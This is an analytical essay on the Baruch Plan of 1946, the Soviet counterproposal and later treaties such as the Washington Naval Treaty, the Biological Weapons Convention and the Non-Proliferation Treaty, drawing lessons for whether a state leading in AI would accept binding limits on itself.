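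The consultants had concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so an inspector at a national plant has to work out what its owners are doing with the material and what they intend. The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states and giving them to an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, which would own and operate all mining, refining and production of the materials that atomic bombs require. It would also run its own reactors and conduct its own research, including research on weapons. Inspection would be much simpler, because any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.

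States could still build power stations and do peaceful research under licence from the Authority, which would supply them with "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope so that it would not readily explode. This was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants admitted that a state could remove the added isotope with a large industrial effort. Groves and some scientists criticised the reliance on denaturing soon after the report became public, and later experience did not support the idea. Without effective denaturing, states could have used power stations that the Authority did not own to get material for a bomb.

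The Authority would also spread its facilities among countries in a "strategic balance". If the UN collapsed and each government seized the plants on its own territory, no state would be the only one with the means to make bombs. The United States would give up its weapons and hand its plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state to the Authority, and other countries would have comparable plants on their soil. Stimson's freeze would have left the Americans ahead, at least for a while, whereas the consultants' plan would have left them roughly level with other countries if every state had carried it out.

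The timing of this was much less clear. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then industrial production and finally explosives. The consultants let the government decide when the United States would stop making bombs, and did not require it to stop when it proposed the plan or even when the Authority began work. They also did not say what would become of the existing bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to keep them for collective security. The consultants intentionally said nothing about punishment for violations because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

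### Baruch's order of stages

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to presidents, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and after some months of argument he accepted the Authority but changed the terms attached to it. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates at the first meeting of the UN Atomic Energy Commission that they were there to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*).

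He made punishment explicit. A state that broke the treaty would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. He also gave private industry a larger role. The Authority would own or manage only activities potentially dangerous to world security and would license or inspect the rest, including much of the mining and refining that the consultants had wanted it to own.

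The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with American disarmament. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister to his prime minister, includes the wording on disarmament. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority full information on how to make them, but only after states had agreed on "an adequate system for control", put it into effective operation and set up punishments. The passage does not specify a date or who would judge whether the system was adequate.

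Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order of stages as a "hidden U.S. veto". If the Soviet Union had signed and the survey had gone ahead, the United States would have learned where the Soviet uranium was and probably something about the state of the Soviet bomb project. If it had then announced that the controls were inadequate, it would still have had all its bombs, plants and secrets, and the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed. So the United States could have stopped the process partway with little loss to itself, while asking other great powers to give up their formal vetoes over punishment.

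The United States had an argument for disarming last. Its conventional forces were demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it regarded the bomb as its deterrent. If it had disarmed first and the Soviets had then cheated, it would have lost the one weapon that offset their armies. One side had to take the first risk, and without outside access to Soviet territory the Americans could not reliably judge what they would be risking. Smaller reciprocal steps might have spread the risk, such as transferring one American plant to the Authority for each region the Soviets opened to surveyors. American officials argued among themselves about the veto, but the Department of Energy found no sign that they considered concessions on the staged transfer.

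The argument over the veto was probably a distraction. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto would make little difference. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued publicly in September 1946 that once a state violated the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war. Baruch had told the public so often that the veto issue was essential that he had little room to compromise. He was using up goodwill on a point that added little to American security, while the order of stages protected his country much better.

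### The Soviet counterproposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June by proposing a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy all their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties in its own law. The Security Council would oversee two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that states kept the agreement. The veto would apply to everything, and measures to ensure compliance would come after the ban.

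Gromyko's ban on bombs applied equally to every state, but only the United States had any. The United States would have had to destroy its whole arsenal before there was a system for checking what the Soviets were building. Baruch had proposed the reverse order, which would have left the Soviet Union exposed instead. The table compares when the United States would have made concessions under each proposal.

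| Proposal | What the United States would give up early | When it would give up its bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | The secrecy of its project | Not specified |
| Stimson, September 1945 | Further bomb work, and the freedom to use its bombs without Soviet and British consent | It would impound them at home at once, with no date for disposal |
| Bush, November 1945 | Basic science, then industrial knowledge | Last, after inspection had begun |
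| Cohen-Pasvolsky, December 1945 | As in the Bush plan | Last, though stages could overlap |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Control of raw materials, then its plants | After the Authority began work, on a date left open |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Little during the survey of Soviet resources | After controls and punishments were in effective operation |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All of its bombs | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

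Historians doubt that the Soviet government expected the Americans to accept this, and they also doubt how much Baruch wanted a deal. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Lindsay concluded that even a halt to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection. If he was right, Stimson's bargain would have failed too. But he was judging from one private conversation, more than a year after Stimson proposed a direct approach.

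### The vote of 30 December 1946

Neither side moved far that autumn. Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October, but then attacked the American plan and Baruch personally before the General Assembly. On 5 December Baruch introduced a resolution to force a decision. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reported that on 20 December delegates accepted the plan in principle by ten votes to none, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion. A committee then adjusted the wording to fit a disarmament resolution the General Assembly had just passed.

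The final vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission was also ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported at the time for the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Commission voted at 3:27 in the afternoon on 30 December. Zaidi and Dafoe later placed the vote in the Security Council, but the Council had eleven members, and ten votes and two abstentions make twelve, the size of the Commission. Canada, one of the ten, sat on the Commission but not on the Council. The Department of Energy dates the vote to 31 December, perhaps because the Commission's report carries that date. The report is on the agenda in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), from 14 February.

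The difference matters because the Commission decided by majority, so neither a Soviet abstention nor a Soviet vote against the report could block it there. But the Commission could only recommend, and Time magazine noted that week, after 28 weeks and 82 meetings, that the next two steps would need unanimity. The abstentions therefore gave everyone reason to expect a Soviet veto in the Council.

Gromyko conceded that the control and inspection bodies could make their daily decisions by majority, but he objected to removing the veto over punishment. Kihss called that veto the only major point of disagreement, but the order of stages was also still in dispute. In the same speech, Gromyko asked the Commission to press on with a treaty along the lines of his June draft, which called for an early ban on bombs, while the adopted report made any such ban one part of a wider control treaty.

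Baruch's June terms had left unclear who would decide when each stage of the transition was complete. The report gave that decision to the Commission. This was fairer in form than leaving it to Washington, and in principle a majority could have ruled against the United States. The Soviet Union had little reason to count on that, since ten of the twelve members had just voted with the United States. The Commission also could not have forced the United States to hand over its bombs.

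In March 1947 the Security Council treated any agreement on parts of the report as preliminary and asked for a second report. That year Oppenheimer, who had done more than anyone to design the Authority, asked Baruch's successor to have the United States leave the talks. Debate continued into 1948, when the General Assembly expressed deep concern at the impasse.

### Bombs during the talks

Neither country interrupted its atomic work while the proposals were being negotiated. According to a history from Y-12, one of the Oak Ridge plants, the plant ran "full tilt" to make enriched uranium throughout the negotiations. In July 1946, while delegates were still responding to Baruch's speech, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The Soviet Union was pushing ahead just as hard, and the American embassy in Moscow reported that the Soviets showed no intention of giving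 up their "gigantic atomic research project".

The American monopoly was much weaker than the diplomacy around it suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at around seven bombs at the end of 1946. Secrecy was so tight that military planners did not know this. One plan from January 1946 targeted 17 Soviet cities and assumed 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. None of the bases from which the bombers would fly had the pits needed to load atomic weapons. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few bombs there were. By the definition used here, the United States did not have a decisive advantage in 1946, although its leaders bargained as if their lead were large and, on Groves's advice, expected it to last.

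The American stockpile was below 20 bombs in 1947 and passed 100 in 1949. The UN Atomic Energy Commission became inactive in July 1949. In August the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

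## Was the American offer of 1946 sincere, and how far does it bear on AI?

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly before the United States had carried out any part of its 1946 offer, the Baruch Plan. Historians therefore have to judge the offer's sincerity from its terms and from what officials wrote and did during the talks. The plan is the nearest precedent for a leading state offering to give up a technology that it expected to keep it dominant. If the Americans never meant to give up the bomb, the plan is evidence only that a leading state can find such an offer useful.

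### A sincere offer that Stalin refused

In the traditional account, the United States made a generous proposal and the Soviet Union wrecked it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and says that Baruch's warning of a world enslaved by fear proved all too accurate. When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman told him that the ten-to-nothing vote was "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". But Truman was praising his own envoy, and most of the ten votes came from friendly governments. Congressman Clement Zablocki still called the plan an "early, serious attempt" at control in his foreword to Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for Congress. Wu, however, faulted the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets required.

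The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was the part of the American offer most likely to have been sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians Gregg Herken and Barton Bernstein, find every indication that its drafters believed their plan could work. The plan would have bound states more tightly than the UN Charter did, and nobody made a comparable proposal for any other weapon in the 1940s.

Soviet records support the other half of the traditional account, that Stalin would not have agreed. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines cables between Stalin and Molotov. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November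 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position on those grounds and asked Stalin to approve a call for permanent control by special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so this concession answered American criticism at little risk. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

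Stalin would probably have rejected the American offer whether or not it was sincere, so his refusal is not evidence either way.

### A plan meant to be refused

Shane Maddock argues in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010) that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The order of the plan's stages is the best evidence for this. Henry Wallace wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. An experienced negotiator could have predicted that the Soviet Union would refuse.

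Officials also had reasons to want talks that failed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe policymakers who expected negotiations alone to calm public fear of the bomb, and who thought they could blame the Soviets if the talks broke down. Baruch's team cared a good deal about appearances. When Gromyko made his counterproposal, the team did not want to reject it openly at such an early stage, so it told reporters anonymously that the United States could not accept it. The leak is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because Gromyko's terms were unacceptable to Washington, and a sincere negotiator might have leaked the same story.

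Some evidence suggests that the offer was not purely a ploy. On 24 May 1946, three weeks before his speech, Baruch wrote to seven senior commanders, including Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, for their views on atomic control and on how to outlaw war itself. An editors' note to the reply from Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, lists the recipients. Baruch may have wanted military backing for a hard line, but if he had been writing only for propaganda, he would have had little need to learn what the armed forces would tolerate. Zaidi and Dafoe also offer other reasons for his changes to the consultants' plan: he wanted to appear as its author, he was concerned for private industry, and he was cautious in case the Soviets cheated.

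### Preferring no agreement

Baruch's team could have been ready to sign its own plan and still content to see it fail. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, most historians conclude that the team did not try harder to reach agreement because it thought the plan already contained every concession the United States could safely make. The team expected the United States to remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades if the Soviets refused, and it preferred that to a riskier agreement.

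This preference depended on a forecast that was badly wrong. From November 1945 General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed it lacked good uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that an Anglo-American purchasing trust controlled 97% of the world's output. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Bush and Conant had estimated in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. The first Soviet test came four years and one month after the first American one.

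Groves won the argument largely because he controlled the secrets. Security rules silenced Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought the Soviets could find enough uranium. Groves also treated his efforts to corner the supply as a state secret, so nobody else could examine them. Truman's belief in early 1946 that the monopoly would last came directly from Groves. In terms of Aarne and Petrie's model, the Americans greatly overestimated P, their chance of winning an unrestrained race.

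A better forecast of Soviet progress would have made refusal less comfortable, but it might not have led to a more generous offer. Several American generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of Soviet progress could have given them the opportunity.

### A government of mixed motives

The word "sincere" fits people better than governments, and American officials in 1946 supported international control for different reasons. Oppenheimer and Lilienthal wanted it for its own sake. Byrnes set up the Acheson committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the only choices were an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies.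 Truman chose Baruch largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. The resulting plan could satisfy all of them because it required nothing risky of the United States until late in the process.

The offer also became less sincere as it took its final form between January and June 1946. In February, news of Soviet atomic spies reduced public support for sharing anything, and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent his "Long Telegram" arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist. The consultants finished their report the following month. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of the year the administration had lost whatever hope of agreement it had and was negotiating only for propaganda.

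This mixed reading fits the evidence best. Maddock explains why Baruch conceded so little, but he has more trouble explaining why the State Department asked for a serious plan. The traditional account explains that request more easily than it explains how little Baruch conceded.

### If Stalin had accepted

If Stalin had signed in the summer of 1946 and let the surveyors in, the United States would have had to decide some years later whether to dismantle its bombs.

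Several things suggest that the United States would have put off giving up the bomb. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure about the rest of the world, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. Groves held that the United States could give up the bomb only once the world had enforceably outlawed war, which he and other opponents of control largely thought impossible. Atomic control would have done nothing about the Soviet troops in Europe that the bomb was meant to offset, so that reason for keeping it would have been as strong at the last stage as at the first.

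The survey would have made staying in the treaty less attractive, because what Americans learned from it would have raised P just as the treaty was supposed to build trust.

The real test might have come before the last stage, however. Until the United States handed over its own plants, it could have left with little loss. Once the Atomic Development Authority had spread its plants among countries, as the consultants proposed, the United States could not have recovered its monopoly by leaving, and its few bombs would have been less useful to it. The process would most likely have stalled before that handover, with American officials finding the controls inadequate, though nobody can know.

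It is also hard to imagine Stalin accepting the American plan with everything else unchanged. A Stalin who let foreign inspectors roam the Soviet Union would have been a very different ruler, and Americans would have had less reason to fear him. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States. With a Soviet government like that, the Americans would have needed the bomb less, so it is easier to imagine them giving it up.

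### Too many reasons to fail

Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for several reasons, and that removing any one of them would probably not have saved the talks. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have done so either.

One obstacle was that inspections open enough to reveal a secret bomb programme would also have shown an enemy where to strike. Zaidi and Dafoe, who take this trade-off from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have satisfied the Americans without looking like a mortal threat to the Soviets. Skobeltsyn expected that any international control body would in reality be American. These fears were reasonable, since American generals were talking of preventive attack.

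The order of the stages was another obstacle, since any order would have exposed one side first, and the two governments disagreed about how strong each of them was. Stalin does not seem to have feared an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or make do with larger conventional forces in the meantime. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran were reducing what trust remained.

Zaidi and Dafoe think only large changes could have altered the result, such as equal conventional and nuclear strength on both sides, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or leaders who worried much more about the distant future. They also list a successful American attack on the Soviet programme, which would have imposed control by force without restraining the United States.

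Their claim is open to some doubt. They acknowledge that the obstacles were interrelated, so a single large change, such as a different Soviet leader, might have removed several together and changed the outcome. They also warn that the whole episode is in some ways one observation. It is limited evidence of a leading state's willingness to bind itself, because the Soviet Union refused the offer and the United States never had to decide whether to keep its word.

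### How AI differs from the bomb

Because the outcome is a single data point, Zaidi and Dafoe recommend learning from how officials formed beliefs and reacted to news along the way. The episode shows that a government with a monopoly can make ending it official policy, but not how often a leader would do so or whether one would follow through. It also doesn't transfer directly to AI, and most of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe list make restraint by the leader less likely.

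Private companies develop most AI, whereas the American government owned the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and could have promised to hand them over. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. It adds that outside the European Union, states have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. A leading state would therefore have to impose the limit on companies that can lobby against it. The armed forces might lose less from limits on companies than from limits on weapons, but only if they did not depend on the same models.

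AI has also had economic value from the start. In 1946 people hoped atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but it had not yet earned anything, so the United States would have given up a weapon and possible future benefits. A cap on AI would cost a leader income it already has. If that loss cut the value of an equal agreement from 1 to 0.9 in Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with W at 1.5 and an 80% chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 25%, up from 17%. The consultants of 1946 hoped to separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones by denaturing the fuel, but denaturing did not work. Separation looks harder still for AI, since a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's.

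Harder verification also makes restraint less likely, because a leading state that cannot check on its rival risks more by stopping. Nuclear tests and missiles are easier to observe from outside than AI development, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts other industries less than controlling AI's would. This difference matters less for 1946 than for later arms treaties, because many American officials were then so sure of their lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests.

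Nothing in the history of AI has frightened people as Hiroshima did. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the fear Hiroshima caused, and exhaustion after a terrible war, made radical plans respectable. Groves shocked a public hearing in late 1945 by remarking that an atomic war would "only" cause 40 million American casualties. Without an example like Hiroshima, a state that leads in AI is under less pressure to offer anything. Fear helped get international control adopted as policy, but even in 1946 the officials who then ran the policy refused to take risks for it.

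A state that led in AI and feared its own systems would have a reason for restraint that Truman lacked. American bombs in storage threatened Americans very little, so the United States had almost nothing to gain from stopping alone. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents to be harder to manage with AI, because AI systems, unlike bombs, can adapt.

Of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons in 1946, the one in strategic value is most often overstated. Once a state can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little, and it can accept a ceiling without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau like this for AI, so every further gain might matter, and a leader has less reason to agree to stop at any particular level. But the United States was nowhere near the nuclear plateau in 1946, when it had about seven bombs and there was wide disagreement about what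 they could do. The lack of a plateau, if AI does lack one, therefore separates AI more from the missile treaties of the 1970s than from the Baruch Plan.

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe saw two remaining differences that favour restraint. They thought today's great powers were less locked into zero-sum competition, which Dodge and Hochberg would dispute. They also thought that governments now know more about each other and that AI research is more open than the Manhattan Project was, so a leader should find it easier to see how close its rival is. But a government that relies on controlling one input, such as advanced chips, could still repeat Groves's mistake. His uranium trust held, by his own count, nearly all the supply on the market, yet this did not keep the Soviet Union from the bomb.

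## When have leading powers accepted binding limits on themselves?

The Baruch Plan never took effect, so it cannot show how a leading power behaves once a limit applies to it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did take effect and are better evidence. The United States led, or could have led, in the weapons each treaty covered, and under each it accepted legal duties to other states. The Washington treaty made it give up a fleet of half-built battleships, while one of the other two required it to give up almost nothing.

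### Battleships

After the First World War, Britain still had the strongest navy, but the United States had the money and shipyards to overtake it. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan for more than 50 first-line ships, which would have put the American fleet ahead of the British. His successor, Warren Harding, instead invited the other naval powers to Washington. Delegates expected a ceremonial opening on 12 November 1921, but Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised them by telling them which ships he wanted to scrap.

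The American share was thirty capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the day), or 845,740 tons, as The Spectator (1921) reported a week later. Fifteen were old. The other fifteen were new, some of them 60 to 80% complete, and the United States had already spent about $330 million on them. Hughes also proposed that nobody build capital ships for ten years, and that the United States, Britain and Japan keep fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls this an "anchor" for the bargaining that followed. Japan wanted 10:10:7 and the US Navy wanted 10:10:5, but the treaty of February 1922 settled on 5:5:3, the same ratio Hughes had proposed. Its other terms were a little softer than his. Japan refused to scrap a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, so the Americans finished two more of theirs and the British built two.

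Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up a good chance of naval supremacy, along with ships it had largely paid for. It also promised not to build new fortifications on its western Pacific islands, which worried the American naval officers responsible for defending the Philippines and Guam. In return it got parity with Britain and a five-to-three advantage over Japan. A companion treaty ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which might have led Britain to fight against the United States in a Pacific war. The United States could still build as many cruisers and submarines as it liked, and it converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

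Money and public opinion explain most of the American decision. The country was in a deep recession, Senator William Borah was leading a campaign in Congress for naval talks, and voters had just rejected Wilson's party. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress probably would not have paid for it. Without the treaty, the Americans might have abandoned a building race halfway while Britain and Japan kept going. Later events support this reading, since the navy did not use its full allowance outside the battleship class, and Congress did not authorise building up to the treaty limits until 1934.

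Britain arguably gave up more, since it had the larger fleet and accepted equality with a rival. But many of its ships were ageing and it could not easily afford to replace them, so it doubted it could keep its lead.

Somogyi and Blanton write that Japan bitterly opposed the ratio and the limits in the Pacific. But according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, saw that accepting a smaller fleet would oblige the Americans to shrink theirs, making them less of a threat. Both accounts can be right, because many of Katō's officers disagreed with him. By the mid-1930s his opponents had won. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, and in 1937 and 1938 it began building two 25,000-ton carriers designed without regard to treaty limits.

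### Why nobody limited aircraft

The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the difference to what each side would have had to show the other. It argues that two rivals that arm against each other often end up with about the same relative strength but less money, so a deal not to arm should leave both better off. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why such deals are rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But, as in 1946, inspectors who see enough to verify the deal may also learn things that help their own side win a war.

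In their model one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. Leaving out a factor for how much the states discount the future, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival spots an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is what it gains from having the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 1, G is 4 and k is 0.05. If the weapon is slow to build, so that λ is 0.05, the deal holds as long as the rival would catch at least about 11% of unfinished attempts. If λ is 0.2, the rival has to catch about 69%.

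Spying alone may be enough to reach 11%, but reaching 69% may take inspectors. Those inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or race ahead than keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if deterring cheating takes less openness than the most that is safe.

Limits on battleships could be checked without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Limits on aircraft and armies could not be checked this way, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army very quickly. Inspections could have revealed violations, as they had in Germany after the war, but Britain did not want foreigners to see how little it had in store. The minister in charge of the navy called this the "bareness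 of the cupboard". If the French had seen it, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them. The Americans feared that inspections would show the Japanese too much about the defences of the Philippines.

This explains which weapons the powers limited better than it explains why the United States wanted a limit at all. According to Coe and Vaynman, if inspections gave away nothing useful, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But their model assumes that both sides know the value of winning, losing and arming, and the chance that an attempt to arm will succeed. In 1946 the Americans and Soviets disagreed about these things. A leader and a follower with such different forecasts may find no terms that both prefer to racing, even with perfect monitoring.

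### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. He ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its stocks and confined research to defensive work such as vaccines. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The army had destroyed the stocks by early 1973.

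Tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs spread from aircraft could infect people over very large areas, so biological weapons had some value. But Nixon thought he did not need them. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Commanders also disliked weapons that took days to work and depended on the wind. Germs were also cheap, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that it was not in the United States' interest to teach poorer countries that a small laboratory could threaten a superpower. Without biological weapons, the main way to kill millions of people would be nuclear weapons, in which the United States had invested enormously.

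Nixon promised not to be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, but he kept the stockpile, and American forces went on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Diplomats had been discussing chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union insisted until 1971 on a single treaty for both. The United States readily accepted a ban on biological weapons, which its armed forces cared less about, but did not sign a ban on chemical weapons until 1993.

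The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody inspects them. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have vetoes. The Soviet Union signed, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped run it, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its biological weapons, but it had never given the Soviet Union a good way to verify this.

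Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, but US acceptance of it is consistent with their theory. They deliberately leave out states that would not arm even without an agreement, and by 1972 the United States was such a state. For states that do want the weapons, their theory would lead us to expect no deal, or one with very intrusive inspections, because a plant that grows germs for weapons can look just like one that makes vaccines. The convention's legal duty made little practical difference to the Americans, who had already stopped, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons and cheated.

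The United States did not resume making biological weapons when it learned of the Soviet program. This is evidence of restraint, but not a hard test of it, because the reasons for not wanting the weapons had not changed. In 2001 the United States also rejected a draft agreement that would have added visits to laboratories and factories. American officials said it would not catch cheaters and would put commercial secrets and defensive research at risk. This is the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe, and this time it was the leading state that refused the visits.

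### Nuclear weapons for five

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest case of a leading power writing rules that mostly bind other states. It forbids members to acquire nuclear weapons unless they had exploded one before 1 January 1967, an exception that covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The United States had nearly 30,000 warheads when it signed in 1968, and the treaty did not require it to dismantle any or to stop making more.

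The United States accepted some duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It may not hand nuclear weapons to other countries, which ruled out a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly owned nuclear missiles. The Soviets had feared that this fleet would give West Germany a share in the bomb. The nuclear states also promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and no penalty for failure. Other members were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

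American officials wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they expected each new nuclear power to make accidents more likely and American threats less effective. China's first test in 1964 had shown that a much poorer country could build a bomb. The historian James Cameron, in *What History Can Teach* (2020), argues that the two superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they worried could make war between them more likely. The treaty fits that description well, since it limited nearly every country except the two that had drafted most of it.

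The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to open their nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, but did not require this of the nuclear states. West Germany and Japan, which were building nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would interrupt production and steal trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem.

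President Lyndon Johnson answered this complaint on 2 December 1967, while diplomats were still working on the text. He said he was asking no country to accept safeguards that the United States would not accept itself, and he offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear plants, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The American promise became a formal agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in December 1980.

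Johnson's offer addressed the commercial complaint, because an American power company would now face the same inspectors as a German one, but it left the military inequality in place. Inspectors in Germany were checking that the country was not making bombs, while inspectors at an American power station could establish only that the plant was not supplying material for bombs, which the United States remained free to make elsewhere. The United States decides which plants are eligible for inspection and can remove them from the list, and the IAEA, with limited staff and money, has chosen to inspect very few. West Germany and Japan both ratified the treaty in the mid-1970s, but it is hard to separate the effect of the offer from that of their dependence on American protection.

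Coe and Vaynman's theory would also predict the exemption for military sites. They expect inspections to be easiest to accept at civilian plants in open societies, where there are few other secrets to find, and hardest at weapons factories and bases. Johnson offered access where it would expose few American secrets, and to that extent the United States gave up little by accepting equal treatment with other countries.

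### Treaties as a way to compete

The historian John Maurer thinks it is a mistake to read agreements like these as signs of cooperation. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), he distinguishes three aims governments have for them: getting rid of weapons, making a surprise attack less tempting, and gaining an advantage. A state seeking advantage tries to limit its rivals more than itself, or to ban for everyone a weapon that would help its rivals more. Most governments contain people with different aims, and a treaty often succeeds because each group gets something it wants.

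It is less obvious why a rival would sign a treaty that puts it at a disadvantage. Maurer suggests that the rival may be deceived, or that its leader may need a diplomatic success at home. The two sides may also judge the long-term effects differently, so that each expects to come out ahead. Or each may gain something different, as in his example of the Washington treaty. It gave the United States a ten-to-six margin over Japan in battleships but banned new American fortifications, which gave Japan a substantial advantage near its own territory.

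His account also fits the part Congress played, since a treaty can at least stop the follower from taking a lead that the leader's legislature will not pay for. When the Senate balked at paying for a large system of missile defences in 1969, American officials who had wanted one began to favour holding the Soviets to the same low number, which led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hughes did something similar with battleships in 1921.

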